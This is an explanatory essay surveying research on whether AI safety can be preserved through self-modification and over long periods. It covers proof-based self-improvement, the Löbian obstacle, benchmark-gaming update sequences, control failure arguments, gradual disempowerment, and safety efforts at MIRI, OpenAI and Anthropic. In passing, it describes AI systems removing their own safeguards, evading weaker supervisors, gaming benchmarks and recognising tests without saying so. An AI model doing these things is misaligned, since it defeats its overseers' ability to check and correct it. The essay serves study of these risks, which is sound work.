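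Systems that modify themselves already exist. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a single program that contains an agent that does tasks and an agent that designs new agents. The program can edit both parts, so it can change how it improves itself. The paper evaluates the results with tests rather than proofs.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a system that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It begins with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the initial program and a utility function, which measures success. The machine works like this:

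1. The searcher produces candidate rewrites and tries to prove a particular claim about each one: that making this rewrite now has higher expected utility than carrying on with the current program.
2. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the searcher.

If the machine carries on without making the rewrite, it keeps searching for others, so the expected utility of carrying on already includes anything better that the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that making the rewrite is better than waiting for any alternative, as long as the axioms are consistent. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the brief time the change takes.

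The theorem holds for any utility function that designers can write down formally, so a Gödel machine with a bad one would get better at pursuing it. The machine also has to ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber wasn't troubled by this, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either", but people often improve programs by trial and error. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, approximates his design with coding agents that edit their own code, and relies on benchmark results instead of proofs. It found that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well the agent will improve itself later.

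### Why a system can't endorse its own proofs

Suppose a power-grid controller, A0, acts only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to hand over to a faster controller, A1, which follows the same rule with the same axioms. A1 will find proofs that A0 hasn't found and face situations that A0 hasn't foreseen, so A0 can't check its actions one by one. It needs a general argument:

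1. A1 will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything A1 does will be safe.

A0 can establish the first step by reading A1's program. The second looks obvious, but A0 has to prove it from T, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. For any statement S, and any axioms T that are strong enough for arithmetic and that a computer can list, Löb's theorem is:

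If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". This is equivalent to "if S is false, then T does not prove S".
2. Add "S is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged set now proves that T does not prove S.
3. The enlarged set is consistent exactly when T does not prove S, so it has proved its own consistency.
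4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged set must be inconsistent. That means T proves S.

Now let S be the statement "cutting the power to every hospital is safe". If A0 could prove from T that all of T's safety proofs are right, it could prove from T that if T proves S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove S. T would also prove that every other action is safe, however dangerous, so it would be useless as a test of safety.

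Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. They were studying "tiling agents", which approve successors that share their important properties, so that the properties repeat from one generation to the next like tiles across a floor.

The obstacle is no reason to doubt T's proofs. A0's designers may have excellent grounds for trusting T, but A0 can act only on what it can prove. The Gödel machine has a similar difficulty, because Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and the machine can't prove that from those axioms.

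### Three generations

A0 can still approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. Let T0 be a basic set of axioms. T1 is T0 plus the axiom "if T0 proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe", and T2 is T1 plus the corresponding axiom about T1.

- A0 uses T2. It can prove that whatever T1 proves safe is safe, so it approves A1, which uses T1.
- A1 can prove the same about T0, so it approves A2, which uses T0.
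- A2 can't prove this about T0, so it can't approve an A3 that uses T0 as well.

Designers who wanted a thousand generations could start with T1000, but any finite set of axioms supports only a limited number of generations. Yudkowsky had hoped for a guarantee that would hold through a billion self-modifications. Each successor also has to reason from weaker axioms than its predecessor, even though it is supposed to be more capable.

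### Proving something about the successor directly

A0 can avoid the obstacle by proving something about A1 that doesn't depend on A1's proofs. Suppose every command that A1 gives passes through a final step that keeps a gas plant between 230 and 400 megawatts. A0 can prove by reading that step that the plant will stay within those limits, even though A0 can't predict A1's decisions. This works if a simple, permanent part of the program can enforce safety, but not if only A1 is clever enough to tell which actions are safe.

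Goertzel suggested something similar in March 2010. He called a system "steadfast" if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period. In his design, a goal evaluator, a tester and a top-level control program stay fixed, while the system can rewrite the programs that search, predict and act. He conjectured that such a system would provably keep both its structure and its goal if the goal evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware.

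He gave no proof. In a follow-up nine days later, *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010), he mentioned some theorems he had sketched, but called them "pretty weak". He suspected that keeping a goal fixed was easier than building an evaluator that updates the goal sensibly as the world changes. His conjecture assumes that such an evaluator already exists.

### Trusting a successor without a proof

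Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might therefore approve a successor because it expects the successor to do well, without proving that all the successor's conclusions are right. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch theorems about such agents in *Understanding Trust*. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to change what that later self will do.

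The simplest theorem from Demski and colleagues concerns an agent that chooses a complete plan at the start, covering every situation it might meet. For any plan in which the agent modifies itself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without the modification. If only outward behaviour affects the results, the two plans are equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer the modification. But they find this result unsatisfying, because the agent never has to trust a decision it hasn't already made. They also think nobody could build a powerful agent that plans everything in advance.

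An agent that makes decisions one at a time can have a good reason to change itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again. Pressing green twice pays $10, pressing red twice pays $5, and pressing one of each pays nothing. If p is the agent's probability that it presses green on the other occasion, the expected payoff in dollars is 10p for green and 5(1 − p) for red. So an agent that thinks p is below one third presses red both times and gets $5. It would get $10 if it could rewrite itself to press green both times. Demski and colleagues have to assume that the agent faces no traps like this one.

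Their theorems also show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. It might be indifferent and do so anyway.

Another difficulty is that real machines can't work out every consequence of what they believe. Logical induction, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2016, is a way of giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. For example, it might give a 10% chance that the billionth digit of π is 7. The probabilities act like prices in a betting market, set so that no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

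A logical inductor eventually learns to trust its own later probabilities. Roughly, if it learned that its later probability for a statement would be above 70%, its current probability would be at least about 70%. This is a form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs. But this trust may take a very long time to develop, and it does not by itself justify trusting the system's later actions.

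*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned paper, tries to make that connection by combining logical induction with the work of Demski and colleagues. Under further assumptions, it derives that the agent's preference for modifying itself, averaged over all its decisions so far, shrinks towards zero. An agent could satisfy this theorem and still want to remove its safeguards on rare occasions, such as at its 10th, 100th and 1,000th decisions, and so on. Acting on that preference once would be enough to remove them.

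MIRI has since moved most of its effort elsewhere, but the 2025 edition of Shallow Review still lists tiling agents as an active topic in AI safety research, with four papers.

### Can an algorithm tell whether safety will survive?

Gumbau Mezquita extends his argument about fixed systems to systems that change. He considers a rule, Φ, that turns each program into its successor. He asks whether an algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe.

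He proves that no algorithm can do this if, among other conditions, Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. He concludes that even when a system is known to be safe today, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next change. In his view, a certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and such a system is no longer general.

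The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, because the theorem covers all programs, including those whose present safety is unknown, and these may be the only difficult cases. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the change Φ turns every program into one that can answer only when the input is 0. No program is safe after the change, so if we ask whether a program known to be safe now will stay safe, an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right.

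Safety does survive in the thermostat example. The proof works for any threshold from 19.7 to 20.3 °C, not just 20, even if the threshold changes every minute. A thermostat could keep adjusting its threshold within that range indefinitely to save energy, and one short proof would cover all its future versions.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict a system to a small set of permitted changes. He regards this as sacrificing some of the system's ability to improve. The sacrifice is trivial for the thermostat but might be very large for a general AI, depending on which changes the AI needs. The theorem can't be used to determine how large it would be.

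He also argues that a second AGI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because someone would then have to certify the supervisor. A weaker supervisor would see only part of what the system does, so the system could misbehave unobserved. This is a good objection to a supervisor that only watches behaviour, but it doesn't apply to a proof checker, which can be much simpler than the system it checks.

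### A system limited to proved changes

Suppose a system may change itself only when a fixed checker accepts a proof that the new version is safe and can't bypass the checker. If the first version is safe, the second is too, and the same reasoning applies to every later version, however many there are, as long as the axioms and the assumptions about the hardware and the world are true.

Some safe changes will have no proof that the checker can verify, just as some safe programs have none. When the checker rejects such a change, the old version keeps running, so the system stays safe but misses an improvement. Gumbau Mezquita also warns that a new version might start acting before anyone has finished checking it. Designers can prevent this by making the new version wait until the check is complete.

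Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that this caution means missing some good updates. They prove that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. As in Turing's proof about halting, someone can write an update that runs the gate on its own code and then makes the verdict wrong. A gate that requires proofs never accepts a bad update, provided that its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

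This may be less serious than it sounds, because the gate can also accept infinitely many good updates. The main question is whether the updates that would make an AI much more capable can come with proofs. At present they mostly can't, because nobody knows how to prove much about a retrained neural network. Designers could keep a fixed gatekeeper around a changing network, but the gatekeeper's world model and specification would have to be good enough for whatever the network became.

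Replacing the proofs with tests lets more updates through, including harmful ones. Moser and colleagues describe a sequence of updates that would each pass a benchmark even though the system was getting worse. With ten tasks, for example, the first version does all ten correctly but exceeds the time limit on each, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another that was still too slow to count. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can do has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

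Self-modification can also make a system harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that if a system keeps expanding the range of patterns it can learn, a finite set of corrections may stop carrying over to new situations. For example, a system corrected on a hundred mistakes might learn only those hundred exceptions and still make similar mistakes elsewhere.

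The Löbian obstacle comes back if a system needs to replace the checker itself. A checker with stronger axioms could approve more changes, but the system can't prove from its old axioms that the stronger ones are trustworthy. People could decide whether to adopt the new checker, since they don't have to derive their trust from the old axioms. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't limit a gate that consults a person. But that person would need good reasons to trust the new axioms, and the system proposing them might be far more capable than the person.

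## Could good outcomes be kept up for decades or centuries?

A system that changed itself only with valid proofs could still fail if one of its assumptions about the world stopped being true, which becomes more likely over a century. Here, the *hazard rate*, h, is the chance that a system fails irreversibly in a given year if it has not done so before. If h is the same every year, the chance of avoiding such a failure for 100 years is (1 − h)¹⁰⁰.

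| Yearly hazard rate | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

If the yearly chance of failure stays constant at any level above zero, failure is certain eventually. But the chance might fall as people learn more and build better safeguards. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the yearly chances add up to 10%, and the chance of never failing is about 90%.

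If the yearly risk of failure falls too slowly, failure is still certain eventually. For example, if the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. But the chance of lasting a billion years is still about 81%. So a proof that a system must fail one day matters little to people alive now unless it includes a timescale.

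The hazard rate also depends on people, because a system that makes mistakes every week can have a very low rate if people notice the mistakes and can correct them. No test lasts a century, so any estimate of the rate has to rely partly on arguments about what would raise or lower it.

### The case that control must fail

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written up Landry's argument for AI safety researchers, think the hazard rate can't fall far enough. Their theory is called substrate-needs convergence. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, evolutionary pressure would push a self-sufficient AGI to keep expanding until it made the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, so the only safe course is not to build one. Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets the theory out in nine steps without endorsing it. They come down to four premises:

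1. The parts of such a system vary. Hardware wears out and needs replacing, code changes as the system learns, and some changes have effects that nobody foresaw.
2. Parts whose effects help them to persist or spread become more common.
3. The conditions that suit machines are deadly to people.
4. No system can control enough of its own effects to stop this process.

Suppose that automated factories run two versions of a maintenance program. By accident, version B orders spare parts slightly too early, so machines running B break down less and gradually outnumber those running A. Nobody chose this, and B has no goals. If the number of machines running B grows 10% a year faster than the number running A, B can go from one machine in a million to half of them in about 145 years. Landry and Ellen expect changes like this throughout the system, many of them taking land, water or clean air from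 people.

The theory applies only to machinery that needs no people. Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, has in mind a system that runs its own mines, chemical plants and chip factories. A general AI that could do the full range of intellectual work but still depended on people to repair its power supply would have a practical reason to keep them alive. But Ellen adds that the theory would also apply to any company or economy that automated its whole supply chain, and companies have good commercial reasons to automate.

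The first two premises are probably true. For the third, Ellen points out that silicon has to be heated above 1,400 °C to melt, while people need roughly room temperature all their lives. But a furnace can melt silicon without heating the rest of the planet, and people already work in chip factories. Ellen accepts that temperature is easy to control locally and says the danger lies in countless subtler conditions that a system couldn't track. So the third premise depends on the fourth, which is the one the argument relies on most.

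Ellen supports the fourth premise by describing what control requires. A system has to detect and model what is happening around it, simulate what will follow, compare that with its goals, and act to correct any difference. Each step misses something, but natural selection acts on every physical effect, including those no sensor picks up.

No system controls all its effects, but the uncontrolled ones don't necessarily build up until everyone is dead. If inspectors find and remove 20% of version B's copies every year, its numbers shrink by 12% a year relative to A's (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88), and it dies out. If they remove only 5%, it keeps growing. The outcome depends on how fast B spreads and how fast inspectors remove it, and nobody has measured either rate.

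Ellen argues that inspections remove the variants inspectors can recognise, so the ones that spread are those that escape detection, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This is a reason to expect trouble, but proving that control is impossible would require showing that harmful variants must always escape, however good the inspections become.

Petillo said that proof was beyond the scope of the post, and Ellen left the formal reasoning out of *The Control Problem* to keep it short. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied in the comments that it uses an unfamiliar analytic language and that people need long conversations before they can understand the argument's outline. A claim this strong needs a proof that other people can check, even if the proof is difficult.

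### Would an aligned system see it coming?

In a reply to Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* (2023), a commenter thought an aligned superintelligence would notice the problem and deal with it. The commenter suggested that it could keep many copies of its software that constantly check one another and switch off any copy that has changed. It could also put most of its industry on uninhabited planets. If all else failed, it could warn people about the danger and shut itself down. The commenter added that the theory has to rule out every such remedy, since any one of them would be enough.

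Ellen answered that checking copies works for individual bits but not for the interacting effects of a whole automated economy, and that a learning system's code is supposed to change. Ellen thought the other replies assume an AI that stays aligned, which the theory says is impossible. The point about checking effects identifies a real difficulty, because a system can easily confirm that a file is unchanged but can't as easily confirm that a new industrial coating is harmless. The objection to the other replies is weaker, because the theory is meant to cover an AI that starts out aligned, and that AI would have some time to act before it drifted.

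It is unclear how long extinction would take. Ellen reports Landry's estimate of less than 500 years. If that means a 99% chance within 500 years, the chance of extinction averages about 0.9% a year. The reasons given are that machines could reuse existing software, copy code exactly and produce new hardware in days or months. These suggest that machines would evolve much faster than animals, but they don't yield a figure of 500 years.

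Petillo treats control as a question of whether errors cancel out or grow. The atoms in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is predictable. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny errors in a forecast of their paths grow until the forecast is useless. The fourth premise is more plausible if a world shaped by a superintelligence would behave like the three bodies, but Petillo leaves open whether it would.

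Control doesn't always require long forecasts, though. The James Webb Space Telescope orbits near a point where the pulls of the Sun and the Earth make small errors grow, and its operators keep it there by firing its thrusters briefly every few weeks. This works because they can measure the drift and correct it faster than it grows. A defender of the theory cited the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight in 2024 after several small lapses combined. The accident shows that control sometimes fails, but the aircraft landed safely and regulators grounded others like it, so it isn't an example of the irreversible failure the theory predicts.

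People can also deliberately forgo an advantage for a long time. One critic gave the example of cattle in India, which most Hindus have refused to eat even though the meat would be useful. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short in evolutionary terms, and that virtually every machine would have to show restraint, because a few that didn't could multiply. Four thousand years is eight times Landry's estimate of the time until extinction, although machines might evolve faster than religions. Ellen's second argument is better, and the outcome would then depend on whether the other machines could stop those few.

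*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* (Yen, 2023) summarises a further argument from Landry. People could survive only behind a barrier that kept machine industry out, and the machines would have to maintain it perfectly for ever. The machines would have no reason to do so, because people would have no labour, ideas or anything else useful to trade. A commenter objected that this only restates the alignment problem, because an AI that doesn't care about people won't protect them. Landry replied that two kinds of agent can stay aligned only to the extent that they share a metabolism. That is hard to believe as a general law, because people poison rats, which share most of their metabolism, and spend fortunes preserving stone cathedrals, which have no metabolism at all.

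Substrate-needs convergence is one way the hazard rate of a fully automated economy might stay high. That possibility is a reason for people to stay in the supply chain and watch for unintended side effects, but it doesn't establish that every such economy would kill them.

### The case that goals could last

Other writers think machines could be far more stable than any human institution. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 essay listed by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that general AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly and pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

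Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and later members read the founding documents differently. Software doesn't have to age, and computers can copy it exactly. Suppose a system keeps its goals in ten files in different places, and each file has an independent 1% chance of damage in any year. The system can detect damage by recalculating a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file does. Once a year it replaces any damaged files with copies of a good one. It loses its goals only if all ten files are damaged in the same year. The chance of that is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰, which adds up to about one in 100 billion over a billion years.

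That figure assumes the ten files fail independently. A war or a flaw in the copying software could ruin all of them at once. The files could also survive intact while the system's understanding of them changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could deal with this by keeping unchanged copies of the original AI systems, or of the founders' simulated minds, and consulting them about new questions. The institution would also have to resist outside attack, so they imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set it up and let it defend itself.

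Holden Karnofsky relied on a similar idea in a series of essays about why this century might be the most important ever, but he named it as one of the series' weakest points. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he wrote that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the case much more fully, but it covers what would be technically feasible, not what people will do. Its case also depends on AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, and nobody yet knows how to build a general AI that does this.

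This argument applies to only part of Landry and Ellen's. Copying and checking could bring the risk of losing a goal close to zero, but a system with perfectly preserved goals could still poison a river because it misjudged a chemical's effects.

Exact copying would preserve a dictator's goals as well as anyone else's, and it would also preserve honest mistakes. If people are 80% sure that they have chosen good goals, locking them in perfectly gives at most an 80% chance of a good future and a 20% chance of a bad one that nobody can end. Letting later generations change the goals allows them to fix mistakes, but also to make the goals worse.

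### A beneficial system in a world that no longer needs people

Even if an AI system stayed good, people might not do well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if no AI tried to seize it and each AI did the job it was given. Nora Ammann of ARIA is a co-author.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people at all. Someone in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and the buyer earns money by doing useful work too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. People influence the system openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they also influence it just by being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues think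 this second kind of influence may be more important, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

If AI did nearly all the work better and more cheaply, both kinds would weaken:

- *The economy.* Workers would lose their wages and their power to strike. Companies would supply whatever the remaining buyers wanted, and some of those buyers might be AI systems.
- *The state.* Governments that live on taxes from AI companies would need their citizens less. Some states that live on oil revenue already pay little attention to what their citizens want. Rulers also need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and AI could replace them.
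- *Culture.* Ideas that destroyed their followers have tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such ideas going without any human followers.

Competition would drive the change. Suppose that half of an industry's output comes from companies that keep people in charge, and the rest comes from companies that hand every decision to AI and grow 5% a year faster. After 50 years, the companies run by people would have about 8% of the market. This could happen even if every company's AI gave its owners honest and correct advice throughout. The selection here is among companies instead of machine parts, so the argument doesn't depend on what temperature suits computer chips.

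People would presumably notice AI replacing them and try to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that remedies in one area can cause trouble in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that doesn't need them. Companies that profit from replacing people could also use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

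Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but no longer decide anything important. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford to live. Relative disempowerment might even satisfy a safety guarantee based only on health and income.

### Does it need misaligned AI?

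Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts the argument unless the AI is misaligned. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies, and aligned AI could invest on their behalf. All income would go to human owners if AIs earn nothing, and governments could tax any money AIs do earn. Owners would also decide what culture gets made, because they would be paying for it.

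Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power, because they would have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them and would be few enough to strike a deal. Davidson therefore thinks the convincing versions of the story are actually about misaligned AI or about a small group gaining extreme power. Davidson guesses that a version in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of these.

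That is a good reply to the claim that *all* people would lose power, but it leaves open that most would. Only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on, so everyone else would depend on the owners' generosity or on the state. If "beneficial" means that people in general do well, a world in which a few dozen people control everything could easily fail that test.

The two sides also use "alignment" differently. An AI that does what its owner wants can help that owner win a race that leaves everybody worse off, whereas one that does what is good for humanity would try to stop the race. Replying to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's co-authors wrote that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might not be able to solve such problems. Suppose several small states are in an arms race and each has an AGI diplomat.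 The diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or they might compete to make threats they can't take back, or refuse a deal because they foresee that it will weaken their side later. The co-author was unsure which would happen, and said it depends on whether these problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

Davidson also built a stronger version of the argument. In it, about 20 companies and several rival blocs compete, and the most profitable AIs to use are ones that spend some resources on pointless projects of their own. Their users come to believe the projects are worthwhile and prefer AIs that play down the long-term cost. More careful people use AI less and slowly lose influence. Davidson found this version more convincing than expected. The argument still requires some misalignment, though not a power-seeking AI.

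Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios leave out the feedback that would slow the process down, such as protest, political conflict and changes of mind, and so describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. That is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and give reasons why it might fail. But they don't show that it would usually fail, and societies have often changed course in ways that nobody extrapolating from trends would have predicted. Jedlička also doesn't promise that resistance would make things safer, since people's reactions to the *expected* arrival of very powerful AI might cause the worst disruption.

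Davidson thinks most of the work can wait, because a slow problem gives people time to study it and respond, with help from better AI. This is reasonable as long as people keep enough power to respond. But the process Kulveit and colleagues describe would remove that power, so mistakes that people could reverse in the first decade might be permanent by the fifth, and the hazard rate would rise even if the AI systems never got worse. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to start measuring the loss of power now, for example by tracking how much of the economy's income goes to AI and what share of large companies' major decisions AI systems make.

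## What have the attempts so far shown?

Preserving an AI's goals for centuries is useful only if someone can first give it good ones. Organised efforts at MIRI, OpenAI and Anthropic have worked on that problem or on tools for it, but all three have since ended or changed direction, as ARIA's did.

### MIRI's plan to build it first

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003, according to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built a community of people interested in the problem.

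In those years the Singularity Institute (SI) also hoped to build a Friendly AI itself. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, an essay that Kaj Sotala co-wrote, describes a two-step plan to develop a perfect theory and then turn it into a working AGI before anyone else builds one. The essay objects that a team willing to use imperfect methods would almost certainly build one sooner. It argues that a 40% chance of finding a method that is 40% safe is better than a 10% chance of finding one that is 100% safe. Those figures give a 16% chance of a safe outcome for the first option and 10% for the second.

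Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the 40% was imaginary. A self-improving AI might change itself a billion times. If each change had an independent one in 100 million chance of corrupting its goals, the goals would survive them all only about 0.005% of the time. He wanted mathematical methods because he knew of no other way to stop those small risks from adding up. He thought people who settled for 40% would never look closely enough to notice the problem.

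His arithmetic is right, but it applies to an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself with no one checking the results. Developers still train and test new models between releases. The critics were right about the race, though they expected messy designs like Goertzel's OpenCog to lead it. The companies that lead it today build very large neural networks that aren't based on a theory of Friendliness.

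### MIRI's mathematics, and what it gave up

In 2013 MIRI made mathematical research its main focus. It wanted to understand how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, trust its successors and handle statements it can't prove. This research produced a clear account of the Löbian obstacle and the theory of logical induction, but no design for an AGI.

In 2017, MIRI began a second programme with a more practical aim. It looked for a new way to build AI without relying on gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by adjusting its parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. It hoped people would be able to see how the resulting system thought. It kept most of this research private.

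In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because their progress was too slow, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

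Soares was writing about the 2017 programme, though people sometimes take his statement as an admission that all of MIRI's mathematics had failed. Other work continued in public, including infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. Some staff also stayed to try to rescue the 2017 research. Because so little of that research is public, outsiders can't work out which of Soares's three explanations is right.

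MIRI changed its priorities again in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. It would probably put policy and communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon's main reasons were that MIRI had lost hope of anyone finding a technical solution in time, and that the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

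One staff member dissented in a footnote. They thought MIRI was better at research than advocacy, and that governments and AI companies were short of solid technical arguments about the risk.

MIRI now holds, in *The Problem* (2024), that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. It has also said that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy, so it has not given up on the original goal.

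### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as people, then run it at scale with vast amounts of computing power. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of research, possibly in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. If an AI could match the best of them, it would produce at least the results people would have reached on their own, and much sooner. People would also need some way to tell whether the AI's research was any good.

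The team's best-known paper, from December 2023, dealt with the related problem of how people could train a model that knows more than they do. The researchers used a weak model, at about the level of GPT-2, in place of the people. It labeled examples, sometimes wrongly, and the researchers trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong one would get 80% if it were trained on correct answers. If training on the weak model's labels gets the strong model to 70%, it has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks, but much less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

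OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly rejected the team's requests for computing power, even though its use never came close to 20%. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

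The plan ran for ten of its 48 months, apparently without most of what it had been promised. This is some evidence about how far to trust a company's voluntary promise when the company's products need the same chips, but very little evidence about whether automated alignment research can work.

A better test came later at Anthropic, where Leike now works. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike, describes a study that gave AI agents the same problem of training a strong model with a weak one. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and tried again, and they did better than human researchers. After a combined 800 hours of work, they had recovered 97% of the performance gap on a set of chat data, at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

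This is encouraging for the Superalignment plan, but the experimenters had the correct answers and could score every attempt. People supervising a superintelligence often wouldn't have those answers.

### Reading a neural network

A readable network would help anyone who wanted to prove something about it. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what calculations a network performs. In a 2021 paper, Anthropic researchers compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hoped it might let people anticipate the safety problems of models that nobody had built yet. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the paper at length.

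An early difficulty was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's activity using many more "features" than the first had neurons, ideally with one meaning per feature.

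In 2024 Anthropic's team extracted millions of features from one of its Claude models. In 2025 it traced how a smaller Claude model produced particular answers, and reported that this gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. That year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that interpretability research was on the right track and had "a real chance of success", but was in a race with AI progress.

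On December 3, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but this had proven difficult. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models had started to misbehave in ways that needed investigating, including attacks on real computer systems. They were also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people could learn less by reading what they wrote.

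*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the newer methods, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. It trains two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the second is trained to recover the numbers from the description alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

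The training rewards a description if the second copy can recover the numbers from it, whether or not it is true. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The tools are much further from being reliable enough to serve as a premise in a proof.

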